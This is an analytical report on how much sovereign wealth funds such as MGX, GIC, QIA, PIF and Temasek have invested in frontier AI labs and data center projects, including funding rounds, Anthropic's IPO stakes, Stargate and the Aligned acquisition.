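# Sovereign wealth fund investment in frontier AI companies and data centers

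## Which state funds invest in AI, and how much have they invested in total?

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. The Gulf states built theirs mainly from oil and gas income, and Singapore built its funds from budget surpluses and reserves. These funds now own shares, property, infrastructure and private companies around the world. IE University's *Sovereign Wealth Funds 2026* (2026) lists 109 sovereign wealth funds with combined assets of $15.1 trillion. Public pension funds and central banks also invest on behalf of states. Analysts call all three "state-owned investors", and the *2026 Annual Report* (2026) from Global SWF, a data firm that tracks them, puts their combined assets at $60 trillion.

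Since 2023, a few sovereign wealth funds have become regular investors in the companies that develop the most capable general AI models (the "frontier labs", here OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) and in the data centers that run those models. IE University counted 30 AI deals between July 2024 and December 2025 in which sovereign wealth funds invested. Only eight funds took part, most of them from the Gulf and Singapore.

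### The main funds

The table lists the seven investors that matter most for AI. The asset figures for Mubadala and Kuwait come from Global SWF's report, as cited by the Middle Eastern business news service Enterprise and The Times Kuwait's *Kuwait invests $9bn in AI and digital sectors*. GIC does not publish its size, and the entries for GIC, QIA and Temasek are rough minimums.

| Investor | Owner | Assets | Main AI role |
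|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | Abu Dhabi, through Mubadala, with the AI company G42 | $49bn fund, partly other investors' money | Invests almost only in AI: labs, chips, data centers |
| Mubadala | Abu Dhabi | $358bn | Founding partner of MGX; AI deals of its own |
| Public Investment Fund (PIF) | Saudi Arabia | $1.2tn | Owns HUMAIN, the Saudi national AI company |
| Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | Qatar | over $500bn | Stakes in labs; a large data center partnership |
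| Kuwait Investment Authority | Kuwait | $1.0tn | Data centers and power, through a partnership |
| GIC | Singapore | over $800bn | Stakes in Anthropic and in data center companies |
| Temasek | Singapore | over $300bn | Many smaller stakes in software and chip companies |

A fund's size is a poor guide to how much it invests in AI. Kuwait's fund is nearly three times the size of Mubadala but rarely invests in technology directly. It entered AI only in June 2025, when it joined a data center partnership led by BlackRock and Microsoft, according to *Concentration and Convergence* (2026), the annual review of the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds (IFSWF). PIF, which has $1.2 trillion in assets according to Enterprise, focuses much of its effort on Saudi Arabia. Of its 20 deals in the IE University study, 11 were Saudi projects or joint ventures. Temasek made the most deals in that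 study, 71, with a median size of $170 million, while MGX made nine, with a median of $4 billion.

### MGX and its $49 billion fund

MGX is hard to classify. Mubadala and G42 founded it in March 2024 to invest across the whole AI industry. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of the country's president. The National (2026) describes MGX as a private investment firm. Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026), which carries CNBC's report, calls it a sovereign wealth fund. Each description is partly right, because MGX answers to Abu Dhabi but has begun to manage other people's money.

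On July 1, 2026, MGX announced that it had closed its first fund, MGX Fund I, at $49 billion, above its $45 billion target. It described the investors only as institutions and private investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg, lists regional sovereign wealth funds, pension funds and large institutions, and presents nearly the whole sum as outside money. That may be right, but "regional sovereign wealth funds" could well include Abu Dhabi's own, and the article adds that MGX invests alongside its Abu Dhabi backers. Some of the $49 billion certainly came from outsiders, but MGX has not published a split, so their share is not publicly known.

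The $49 billion also overlaps with what MGX had already invested. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* lists the data center company Khazna and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance among the 14 companies the fund has backed, and MGX made both investments in early 2025, more than a year before the fund closed. Adding the fund to MGX's earlier deals, or to the spending of any Gulf fund that put money into it, would therefore count some dollars twice. IE University lists MGX at $50 billion in its ranking but warns in a footnote that the figure is a target that includes third parties' capital and borrowing.

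### Pledges, commitments, deployed money and deal value

Much of the confusion about sovereign money in AI comes from mixing four quantities.

The biggest numbers in the news are pledges of future investment. According to Reuters' *US AI Boom Drew Half of All Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments* (2026), Abu Dhabi has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, Qatar $500 billion over a decade, and Saudi Arabia up to $1 trillion. In 2025, sovereign wealth and public pension funds worldwide invested $132 billion in the United States across all sectors. At that pace, they would need 22 years to fulfil the three Gulf pledges.

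A commitment is a binding promise to pay, usually in instalments as a fund or project calls for the money. Deployed money has already been paid. MGX's $49 billion consists of commitments. People often write "deployed" where "committed" would be more accurate. For example, $36.2 billion made PIF the biggest spender of 2025 in Global SWF's ranking, but Reuters described that money in January 2026 as committed and said most of it "will go to" a takeover.

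The Electronic Arts takeover also shows the problem with the fourth quantity, deal value, which is the full price of a transaction regardless of who pays it. PIF and two American investment firms agreed in 2025 to buy the games company for $55 billion. The deal has little to do with AI, but it is a useful example because PIF's own share has been estimated. Global SWF attributes 80% of PIF's $36.2 billion to the deal, or about $29 billion, and GulfBase (2026) puts the figure at $28.8 billion. The partners and lenders cover the rest. A count by deal value credits PIF with all $55 billion, nearly double its outlay. IE University reports a smaller PIF contribution of about $20 billion, in which case the count would be nearly triple the outlay.

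The distortion grows when several funds join one deal. In December 2024, GIC, Temasek, MGX and QIA joined a $10 billion funding round for the data company Databricks. IE University counts that round once in its overall total but in full for each fund in its ranking, so the ranking adds up to about $496 billion, compared with an overall total of $404 billion. In the study's summary, IE University describes MGX's $41.5 billion as "identifiable commitments", but in the main text it describes the same figure as the combined value of the deals MGX joined. Only the second description can be right, because the listed deals include whole rounds that many other investors helped fund.

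Sovereign funds seldom publish how much they each put into a shared deal. Of the 23 deals in the study that two or more sovereign funds joined, only one, the purchase of a stake in the German electricity grid operator TenneT, had a public figure for each fund's investment. The total value of an AI funding round is therefore usually only an upper limit on what a fund paid.

### How much in total

State-owned investors put $66 billion into "artificial intelligence and digitalisation" in 2025, according to the most widely quoted figure, which comes from Global SWF data in The Star's *Sovereign funds move into tech with US$15 trillion*, a Bloomberg story. Mubadala invested $12.9 billion of this, Kuwait $6 billion and QIA $4 billion. The same story reports that the seven main Gulf funds invested $126 billion across all sectors, or 43% of the world's state-owned investment. This implies a world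 total of about $293 billion, of which the $66 billion is about 23%.

Global SWF's own summary has slightly different numbers: $278 billion in 562 deals, with $119 billion from the Gulf seven. These are probably better, because 119 is 43% of 278, while the $293 billion total isn't reported anywhere and was only calculated by division. Using them raises the AI and digital share only from 23% to 24%.

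Kuwait's figure of $6 billion in digital assets for 2025 looks more doubtful. Enterprise puts the fund's total spending that year at $6.5 billion, which would leave only $500 million for everything else. The Times Kuwait, describing the same report, gives the $6 billion as a five-year total and adds $3 billion for AI. The $6 billion is best treated as an upper limit for 2025.

A larger problem is that much of the $66 billion may not have gone to AI. Enterprise puts technology at 12% of the year's total, or about $33 billion, so at least half of the $66 billion must have gone to assets in other categories, such as infrastructure and real estate. Global SWF, which reports AI as its own category, counts only $21 billion from all state-owned investors over the past six years. Even if all of that had been invested in 2025, it would be less than a third of the $66 billion. Mubadala ($4.9 billion)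 and two other Abu Dhabi funds (about $2.2 billion together) invested roughly $7 billion in AI in 2025. If Enterprise and Global SWF define AI the same way, investment in AI in the narrow sense was therefore between $7 billion and $21 billion that year.

Other counts differ by more than their headlines suggest.

| Count | What it adds up | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global SWF, all sectors | Investors' own outlay, including pension funds | – | $217bn | $278bn |
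| Global SWF, AI and digital | The same | – | $28bn | $66bn |
| S&P Global, all sectors | Full value of deals with a sovereign wealth fund | – | $67bn | $200bn |
| IFSWF, digital | Disclosed equity in software and digital infrastructure | $20.5bn | $14.7bn | $18.3bn |

S&P Global's *Sovereign wealth fund private market deals soar, pension fund activity slows* (2026) reports that investment tripled, from $67 billion in 2024 to $199.9 billion by mid-December 2025. Global SWF reports a 35% rise, to about $180 billion, for sovereign wealth funds without pension funds. S&P Global counts the full price of each transaction, including $55.2 billion for Electronic Arts, but it covers far fewer deals than Global SWF, with 150 in 2025 compared with 324. Covering fewer deals affects the total more in a year without giant takeovers, and S&P Global's 2024 total is about half of the $136.1 billion that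 Economy Middle East's *GCC manages 38 percent of global SWF assets in 2024* reports from Global SWF. In 2025, including the full price of Electronic Arts offset much of this difference. Counting only PIF's $28.8 billion for that purchase would reduce S&P Global's total to about $174 billion.

The figures for earlier years are less complete. Global SWF put 2024 investment in "digitisation", which also includes space companies, at $27.7 billion, according to Hit 96.7's *Abu Dhabi's Mubadala overtakes Saudi Arabia's PIF as world's top wealth fund*. That was about 13% of all state-owned investment, so the digital share nearly doubled within a year. For 2023, Global SWF's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) records $124.7 billion of investment by sovereign wealth funds in all sectors but gives no AI figure. The Times Kuwait's totals for 2020 to 2025, $21.2 billion in AI and $107.6 billion in other digital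 assets, set an upper limit. Subtracting 2024 and 2025 leaves about $35 billion for 2020 to 2023 combined. On the broad measure, state-owned investors therefore put between $94 billion and $129 billion into AI and digital assets from 2023 to 2025.

IFSWF's series shows less money invested in 2025 than in 2023. It includes only direct investments that sovereign wealth funds chose to disclose, so it probably misses much of the growth. It is still a reason for caution about the size of the increase that Global SWF reports.

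Global SWF's *2026 GSR Scoreboard* (2026) reports that state-owned investors invested a total of $143.6 billion in the first half of 2026, including a record $53.9 billion from the Gulf funds. Technology was the Gulf funds' most popular sector, "fueled by AI", but the firm's summary doesn't give a figure for AI investment. If digital investment had stayed at its 2025 level, it would have totaled about $33 billion over the six months.

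The highest estimate, from a July 2026 study by IE University, is $118.5 billion in AI deals in the eighteen months to December 2025, or 29% of the value of all deals involving a sovereign wealth fund. This is more than five times Global SWF's figure for narrow AI over six years. Much of the difference arises because IE University counts entire funding rounds and the full announced size of data center partnerships, so its total overstates what the funds themselves paid. The total also leaves out undisclosed deals, and the study's editor, Javier Capapé, called the disclosed ones the tip of the iceberg, according to Eastmoney's *地缘政治重塑投资版图 主权财富基金加码AI并转向国家战略* (2026).

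### Compared with Big Tech and with AI fundraising

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, by Tom's Hardware's count, most of it on data centers and their equipment. The $66 billion from state-owned investors equals 16% of that. The gap is widening. IFSWF puts the 2026 capital spending of the largest cloud companies at about $750 billion. If state-owned investors keep up their pace of early 2026, their total investment this year across all sectors will be less than two-fifths of that sum.

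The $66 billion can also be compared with the money that AI companies raise. The data firm Dealroom counted $416.6 billion for 2026 up to the start of July, which Ya Libnan describes as nearly double the figure for 2025. The 2025 total must therefore have been a little over $208 billion, and $66 billion is a bit less than a third of that.

Neither percentage is a share, because the $66 billion is not part of either total. It includes telecom networks and data centers that have little to do with AI. When a fund buys an existing data center company, the money goes to the previous owners, so it isn't counted in Big Tech's capital spending or in an AI company's fundraising. The two totals also overlap. A lab raises money from investors and pays much of it to Amazon or Google for computing power, and those companies build data centers to supply it, so the same dollar from a sovereign fund can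 be counted in both totals.

The narrow AI figure is more comparable to Dealroom's total. It is no more than $21 billion, which would mean that state-owned investors supplied at most about a tenth of what AI companies raised in 2025. They could have supplied more if Global SWF's AI count leaves out investments by MGX, which is not one of the firm's seven Gulf funds.

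## How much of the frontier labs' funding comes from sovereign funds?

Nearly every large funding round at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI since October 2024 has included at least one sovereign wealth fund. Based on the available figures, these funds appear to have supplied less than a tenth of OpenAI's record March 2026 round and probably around a tenth of all the money Anthropic raised before its stock market listing. Their share of OpenAI's November 2026 round may be much higher.

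The table lists the main rounds. Post-money valuation is the value put on a company immediately after a round, including the money raised. "Share sold" is the amount raised divided by that valuation. It is the combined share of all investors in the round, so state-owned investors got a smaller share.

| Round | Raised | Post-money valuation | Share sold | Main state-owned investors and role | Amount known |
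|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2024 | $6.6bn | $157bn | 4.2% | MGX (participant) | – |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $40bn | $300bn | 13.3% | MGX (probable, unconfirmed) | – |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122bn | $852bn | 14.3% | MGX (co-lead) | – |
| OpenAI, November 2026, first part | $11bn | $1.26tn | 0.9% | MGX, in a group from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Group: "billions", reported |
| Anthropic Series F, September 2025 | $13bn | $183bn | 7.1% | GIC, QIA (participants) | GIC: over $4.5bn across Series F, G and H |
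| Anthropic Series G, February 2026 | $30bn | $380bn | 7.9% | GIC (lead), MGX (co-lead), QIA, Temasek (participants) | See Series F |
| Anthropic Series H, May 2026 | $65bn | $965bn | 6.7% | GIC (co-lead), MGX, Temasek (participants) | See Series F |
| xAI, May 2024 | $6bn | $24bn | 25% | None directly | – |
| xAI, December 2024 | $6bn | about $50bn, reported | about 12% | MGX, QIA, Oman Investment Authority (participants) | – |
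| xAI, January 2026 | $20bn | about $230bn, reported | about 9% | MGX, QIA, HUMAIN (participants) | HUMAIN: $3bn |

### How to bound an undisclosed stake

Anthropic raised $30 billion in its Series G at a post-money valuation of $380 billion, so it sold 30/380, or 7.9%, of the company. Dozens of investors shared that stake, so GIC, MGX, QIA and Temasek together must have received less than 7.9%.

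Subtracting money known to have come from investors other than sovereign funds gives a tighter limit on the sovereign funds' share. According to Anthropic (2026), the $65 billion Series H included $15 billion that hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) had already promised, $5 billion of it from Amazon. That leaves at most $50 billion for everyone else, or 5.2% of the company. The real limit is lower because the chipmakers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also invested undisclosed amounts.

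Subtracting other investors' known commitments makes a much bigger difference for OpenAI's March 2026 round. OpenAI raised $122 billion by selling 14.3% of the company, but it had announced in February that $110 billion would come from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. That left $12 billion, just under a tenth of the round, for MGX and all the other investors, so MGX could have bought at most 1.4% of OpenAI.

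Some reported valuations exclude the money raised in the round, which has to be added before dividing an investment by the valuation to calculate a stake. A stake also shrinks whenever the company issues more shares. An investor who held 1% of Anthropic after Series G and bought no more shares would have held about 0.93% after Series H.

### OpenAI

MGX has been OpenAI's most regular sovereign backer. It joined the October 2024 round, led by Thrive Capital. OpenAI didn't name its investors, and *IT'S OFFICIAL* (Mathews, 2024) relies on Bloomberg for MGX's participation.

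By March 2026, MGX was co-leading an OpenAI funding round. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) describes this as MGX's fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI, which implies five earlier purchases. Only the October 2024 round and an October 2025 sale of existing shares are easy to identify. The $40 billion round that SoftBank led in 2025 is the obvious candidate for at least one of the other three, but this is an inference, so the table marks it as unconfirmed.

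In a secondary sale in October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of their own shares at a valuation of $500 billion. OpenAI received none of that money, though it had raised the same amount from new shares a year earlier. Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX Joins US$6.6 Billion Share Sale Of OpenAI* lists five buyers: Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Dragoneer, MGX and T. Rowe Price, although some outlets credited the whole purchase to MGX. The five together bought 1.3% of the company, but how much of that MGX bought is unknown.

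OpenAI scaled back its latest funding round, for which it first sought up to $30 billion at a valuation as high as $1.5 trillion. By late October it had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and investors from the UAE were leading the round with the American investment firm Coatue, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*. That valuation excludes the new money, so the table adds $11 billion to it.

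On November 6, OpenAI closed the first $11 billion. Investors confirmed that SoftBank and MGX had taken part, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Deutscher (2026) reported the same day, in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, that up to $9 billion more could follow.

The UAE's share of this money could be large. *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元*, from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, reported just before the closing that a UAE group including MGX was expected to be the largest investor. The group had promised billions of dollars, while SoftBank and Coatue were each discussing hundreds of millions. If the group paid its money into the first part, it could have supplied anything from about a fifth of the $11 billion to most of it. Its stake in OpenAI would still be less than 0.9%,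 because the company's valuation is now so high. Some of the promised money may belong to the second part, and it isn't clear how MGX and the other UAE investors split the total.

### xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took Gulf money early. Kingdom Holding, a Saudi company in which PIF owns about 17%, invested in its May 2024 round, though no sovereign fund did so directly. In December 2024, xAI named MGX, QIA and the Oman Investment Authority among the investors in its next round, which raised $6 billion. MGX and QIA invested again in the $20 billion round of January 2026.

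PIF's AI company, HUMAIN, also joined the January round and, unusually, disclosed what it paid. Its $3 billion was 15% of the round and bought about 1.3% of xAI. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and the combined company at $1.25 trillion. HUMAIN's stake became roughly 0.25% of SpaceX. The other Gulf investors' xAI shares also became SpaceX shares, so xAI no longer has its own list of shareholders.

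### Anthropic

Sovereign funds first acquired shares in Anthropic through the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had invested in the company in 2021 and collapsed the following year. To repay customers, lawyers had to sell FTX's assets, including a stake of roughly 8% in Anthropic.

In March 2024, FTX's bankruptcy estate sold about two-thirds of its Anthropic stake for $884 million. The largest buyer, a company owned by Mubadala, spent about $500 million. Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. The estate sold the rest of the stake later that year. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an article from a platform for trading private company shares, incorrectly gives $884 million as the price of the whole stake.

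At that price, $500 million bought about 3% of Anthropic, probably a larger share of the company than any sovereign fund has bought in a single deal since. The money went to FTX's creditors, so it doesn't count as funding for the lab, but the purchase does matter for ownership. If Mubadala kept the shares, Abu Dhabi's total holding today is well above what MGX has reported for itself.

Eighteen months later, sovereign funds were buying new shares directly from Anthropic. Three American firms led its Series F round, and Anthropic's announcement listed GIC and QIA among 19 "significant investors". The list also included the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a Canadian public pension fund.

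Within five months, sovereign funds went from being two of many investors to helping lead what was then Anthropic's largest round. GIC (2026) announced in February that it had led Series G alongside Coatue. MGX, which already owned some Anthropic shares, was one of the co-leads, a rank below the leads. Four American investment firms led Series H, with GIC as one of six co-leads and MGX and Temasek as ordinary participants.

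Being named a round's lead investor is a weak guide to how much a fund contributed. *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, a Reuters list published by KSL, names 15 key investors. GIC is the only sovereign fund among them, and the list credits it with leading Series G. *Comment Notable Capital, GIC et Baillie Gifford ont massivement misé sur Anthropic* (2026), Le Fil IA's French summary of a TechCrunch article, puts GIC's spending on Anthropic over three rounds at a little more than $4.5 billion. Even if nearly all of that had gone into Series G, GIC would have supplied only about 15% of the round's $30 billion.

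### What Anthropic's listing revealed

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, at $83 each. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion, or about $93.5 billion including extra shares bought by the banks. The offering is the best source of evidence on sovereign stakes in any frontier lab because it put a market price on them and led to the partial disclosure of two funds' holdings.

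GIC's stake is the clearer of the two. It owns about 1% of Anthropic, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). This fits the $4.5 billion figure well, since that amount would have bought 1.2% of the company if spent entirely at the Series G price, and the new shares issued since then would have reduced that to about 1%. GIC is one of Anthropic's largest investors and plans to keep its shares after the IPO, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026).

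The public figure for MGX's investment in Anthropic is its unrealised gain. Varghese reports that an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg the gain was about $20 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17. At that price, Anthropic was worth just under $1.8 trillion, so the gain equals about 1.1% of the company. MGX's whole stake is larger, because its value also includes what MGX paid.

Comparing this 1.1% with Amazon's and Google's stakes takes some care because the published figures for those stakes differ. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that, according to the final prospectus, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering and Google 13.4%. The often-quoted 14.7% and 13.7% come from the preliminary filing, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) describes. That filing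 assumed a price of $74 a share. At $83, the $10 billion that Google spent alongside the offering bought fewer new shares.

The prospectus percentages and the $1.8 trillion valuation use different share counts. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of the roughly 13.3 billion that existed after the offering. The valuation is "fully diluted", meaning it also counts shares that don't exist yet, such as those Amazon would get by converting its loans to Anthropic into stock. Dividing the $1.5 trillion valuation at the offering by $83 a share gives about 18 billion shares. MGX's $20 billion gain equals about 206 million shares, which is 1.1% of the 18 billion but 1.5% of the 13.3 billion, and only the 1.5% is comparable with Amazon's 14.6%.

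The figure for GIC's stake is ambiguous in the same way. Its "about 1%" was worth roughly $15 billion at the offering price if the percentage is fully diluted, and $11 billion if it isn't.

How much more than 1.5% MGX owns depends on when it bought its shares. Anthropic's valuation has grown 4.7 times since Series G, but part of that growth was money from new investors, so each dollar invested in that round has grown only about fourfold. If MGX had bought all its shares in Series G, it would have paid about $7 billion for shares now worth $27 billion, or about 2% of the existing shares. But MGX bought at several prices. Its earlier shares were probably cheaper, which would lower this estimate, while those from Series H and the public offering cost more, which would raise it.

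MGX is very unlikely to own more than 5%. Above that level, US rules require a company to name holders of its voting shares in its prospectus. A 5% stake would have been worth about $65 billion at the first day's close. With a gain of $20 billion, MGX would have had to pay $45 billion for it, nearly as much as its entire $49 billion fund. GIC owns about 1%. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that no venture capital firm owns more than 5% either.

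A reasonable guess is that sovereign funds supplied around a tenth of Anthropic's funding. The company had raised $141 billion by the time it filed for its listing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). GIC's $4.5 billion is 3% of that. If MGX paid about $7 billion, the two funds together supplied about 8%, or somewhat less if MGX spent part of the money in the public offering or on shares from earlier investors. QIA and Temasek would add to the total, but neither has disclosed an amount. Amazon and Google together had put in about $41 billion, or 29%, before the listing.

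## How much sovereign money goes into AI data centers?

Sovereign wealth funds have joined data center projects whose announced costs total well over $600 billion, though much of the capacity hasn't been built yet. The funds' own share is far smaller, because other investors also contribute and lenders often cover most of the cost.

### How a data center is financed

Developers usually set up a separate company to own a large data center. Equity investors own the company and provide part of the money, and lenders provide the rest. A tenant, often a hyperscaler, signs a long lease, and its rent repays the lenders (Bank for International Settlements, *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, 2026). The tenant may also own a minority stake in the company.

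Lenders care about the lease at least as much as the building. In Michigan, the developer Related Digital and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a 974-megawatt campus partly with $14 billion of notes. KBRA (2026), a credit rating agency, rated the notes BBB, near the bottom of investment grade. Oracle has leased the whole campus, and its parent company guarantees the rent. The lenders depend mainly on Oracle's ability to pay and on the builders finishing the campus. Kohli, Solomakhina and colleagues (2026) warn in *Financing the Data Center Boom* that construction delays can give a tenant the right to cancel its lease.

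Data center projects vary widely in how much they borrow. Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana raised $27 billion in loans and only $3 billion in equity, according to World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?* A Blackstone trust is paying $1.9 billion to buy into a $5 billion portfolio of Amazon data centers, with debt covering half of the total and Amazon keeping a quarter of the equity, according to Global Data Center Hub's *BXDC's $5 Billion AWS Deal Runs on $1.9 Billion of Cash* (2026). These deals show how little a sovereign fund might pay for a stake in a big project, though neither is a sovereign fund's.

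| Project | Total | Debt | Equity | Cost of a third of the equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Hyperion | $30bn | $27bn | $3bn | $1bn, or 3% of the total |
| AI Infrastructure Partnership (target) | $100bn | $70bn | $30bn | $10bn, or 10% |
| Blackstone and Amazon | $5bn | $2.5bn | $2.5bn | $0.8bn, or 17% |

Borrowing makes the equity riskier because lenders are repaid first. If a project with 10% equity lost 10% of its value, the owners would lose their entire investment. With 30% equity, they would lose a third of it.

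Announced totals also differ in what they cover. The industry measures a data center by the electric power it can use, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, or 1,000 MW). Kohli and colleagues estimate that an AI data center costs $8 billion to $14 billion per gigawatt as an empty shell, and $21 billion to $31 billion with chips and servers included.

### The AI Infrastructure Partnership

BlackRock, its subsidiary Global Infrastructure Partners, Microsoft and MGX formed the AI Infrastructure Partnership in September 2024. Nvidia and xAI joined in March 2025. The Kuwait Investment Authority and Temasek also joined, as "financial anchor investors". SiliconANGLE (2025) says both funds joined in March too, but IFSWF says the Kuwaiti fund joined in June.

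The partnership wants to raise $30 billion of equity and add debt to bring the total to as much as $100 billion, according to Aligned Data Centers (2026), which it later bought. At $100 billion, it would have about $2.33 of debt for each dollar of equity.

The state funds would supply at most $30 billion in equity, and probably less, because companies and private investors are supposed to provide some of it. If MGX, Kuwait and Temasek together provided half of that equity, they would pay $15 billion, or 15% of the $100 billion. None of the three has published its contribution.

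### The $40 billion purchase of Aligned

The partnership's first investment was Aligned Data Centers, a Texas company that builds data centers and leases them to cloud and AI companies. The partnership agreed to buy it jointly with MGX and Global Infrastructure Partners in October 2025, and they completed the purchase on July 21, 2026. Dina (2026), in *Aligned Data Centers sold for $40bn in record deal*, calls the deal the largest data center acquisition on record. The sellers were funds managed by the Australian firm Macquarie, along with the funds' co-investors.

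MGX took part in the deal both directly and as a founder of the partnership. Kuwait may also have taken part in two ways, since it had a role in the partnership and its infrastructure arm, Wren House, hired the law firm Milbank (2026) to advise it on the acquisition. Temasek is known to have taken part only through the partnership.

The $40 billion figure is Aligned's enterprise value, which counts the company's debts as well as its shares. A buyer pays the owners only what is left after subtracting the debts, and can borrow part of that too, so the buyers did not put up $40 billion in cash. CommercialSearch's *AI Consortium to Acquire Aligned Data Centers in $40B Deal* reports that Aligned had lined up over $7 billion of debt and $5 billion of new equity in January 2025. If the buyers used the partnership's planned mix of 30% equity, they needed about $12 billion of equity, which the state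 funds shared with BlackRock's investors and others.

White & Case, another law firm, nevertheless lists Aligned at the full $40 billion in *Spreading the wealth*, alongside the Electronic Arts takeover. The firm values all acquisitions linked to sovereign funds from January 1 to December 11, 2025 at $145.9 billion. If that total includes both deals at full price, they make up 65% of it.

The purchase added no computing capacity, because it only changed who owns data centers that already existed or that Aligned was already planning. The sellers may invest the proceeds in new data centers, but the deal doesn't require them to.

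Aligned advertises 51 campuses and more than 6.4 GW of "operational and planned capacity", without saying how much is operational. The price works out at about $6.3 million per megawatt, less than the $8 million to $14 million per megawatt it costs to build an empty shell, so much of the 6.4 GW is probably still only planned.

New construction depends more on the additional $5 billion that the buyers committed at closing. Spending it only on shells would fund roughly 360 to 625 MW, or about 1.2 to 2.1 GW if lenders supplied 70% of the cost. Aligned has shown that it can borrow. In March 2026 it obtained a $2.58 billion credit facility secured on six of its American sites, according to Milbank, and a week after the sale closed it raised another $1.18 billion by selling asset-backed securities.

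### Stargate

Stargate, the largest of these projects, was announced at the White House in January 2025. The plan was to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centers for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. OpenAI named SoftBank, Oracle, MGX and itself as the first equity funders and made SoftBank responsible for the financing, but didn't say in the announcement how much each partner would contribute.

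The Information, a technology news site, gave the most detailed account, reporting that SoftBank and OpenAI would each commit $19 billion and own 40%. Press accounts differ on whether the other two partners, Oracle and MGX, would commit about $7 billion each or $7 billion between them. If ownership was proportional to investment, $19 billion for 40% implies total equity of $47.5 billion. That leaves $9.5 billion for everyone else, which is enough for $7 billion combined but not for $7 billion each. MGX's commitment would then be less than a tenth of the first $100 billion and less than 2% of the full $500 billion.

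It is unclear whether MGX has paid that money, and MGX hasn't published a figure. The UAE has separately agreed to invest in Stargate's American sites, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times that gives no amount.

The way the sites are being built makes a large payment by MGX harder to assume. The January announcement described one company that would invest the money, but in practice other companies own and finance many of the sites:

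- **Michigan:** Related Digital and Blackstone are financing the campus that Oracle has leased, which is part of Stargate.
- **New Mexico:** Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.
- **Shackelford County, Texas:** Vantage Data Centers is building the Frontier campus for OpenAI.

In August 2026, OpenAI also leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The campus alone would match the capacity OpenAI originally planned for all of Stargate.

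Sovereign money can still reach these sites through the companies that build them. Crusoe, the developer of Stargate's first campus, in Abilene, Texas, raised about $1.4 billion in October 2025 in a round that Mubadala's asset management arm co-led. Crusoe has other projects, so only some of that money would have gone to Abilene.

Construction has started but is well short of the original plan. OpenAI began using the first Abilene buildings in 2025, and the campus was still under construction in August 2026, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*. The New Mexico site was unfinished in September. Work at Frontier was well under way by October, but Texas did not approve a gas plant big enough for the campus until November 19, according to Thomas (2026) in the Cleanview newsletter. The previous permit covered less than half of what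 the campus needs.

Nobody has published a total for the partners' spending. ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), summarising the trade publication Datacenter Knowledge, said in July that the organisers still had to prove they could turn a $500 billion idea into working infrastructure. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*, reported that by September the two companies were looking for sites of only 20 to 30 MW to use while the gigawatt projects were being built. A 30 MW site has 3% of the capacity of a 1 GW campus.

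More sovereign money wouldn't necessarily speed up data center construction. Kohli and colleagues identify electricity supply, rather than capital, as the main limit on new data centers. American projects built in 2022 took five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operations, compared with less than three in 2008.

### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is a separate project in Abu Dhabi, led by G42 with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. It is a 1 GW cluster costing $30 billion, and the first phase of a planned 5 GW campus. The price of $30 million per megawatt is close to the top of the range for a fully equipped data center, so it probably includes the chips. The UAE can import these only with American approval.

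The partners haven't published how they divide the $30 billion. State money could enter through G42, in which Mubadala owns a stake, or through Khazna, the data center company that is building the site and is partly owned by MGX. Both companies also have private shareholders and can borrow, so the state's share is probably well below $30 billion.

On October 26, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described the first 200 MW as due in 2026.

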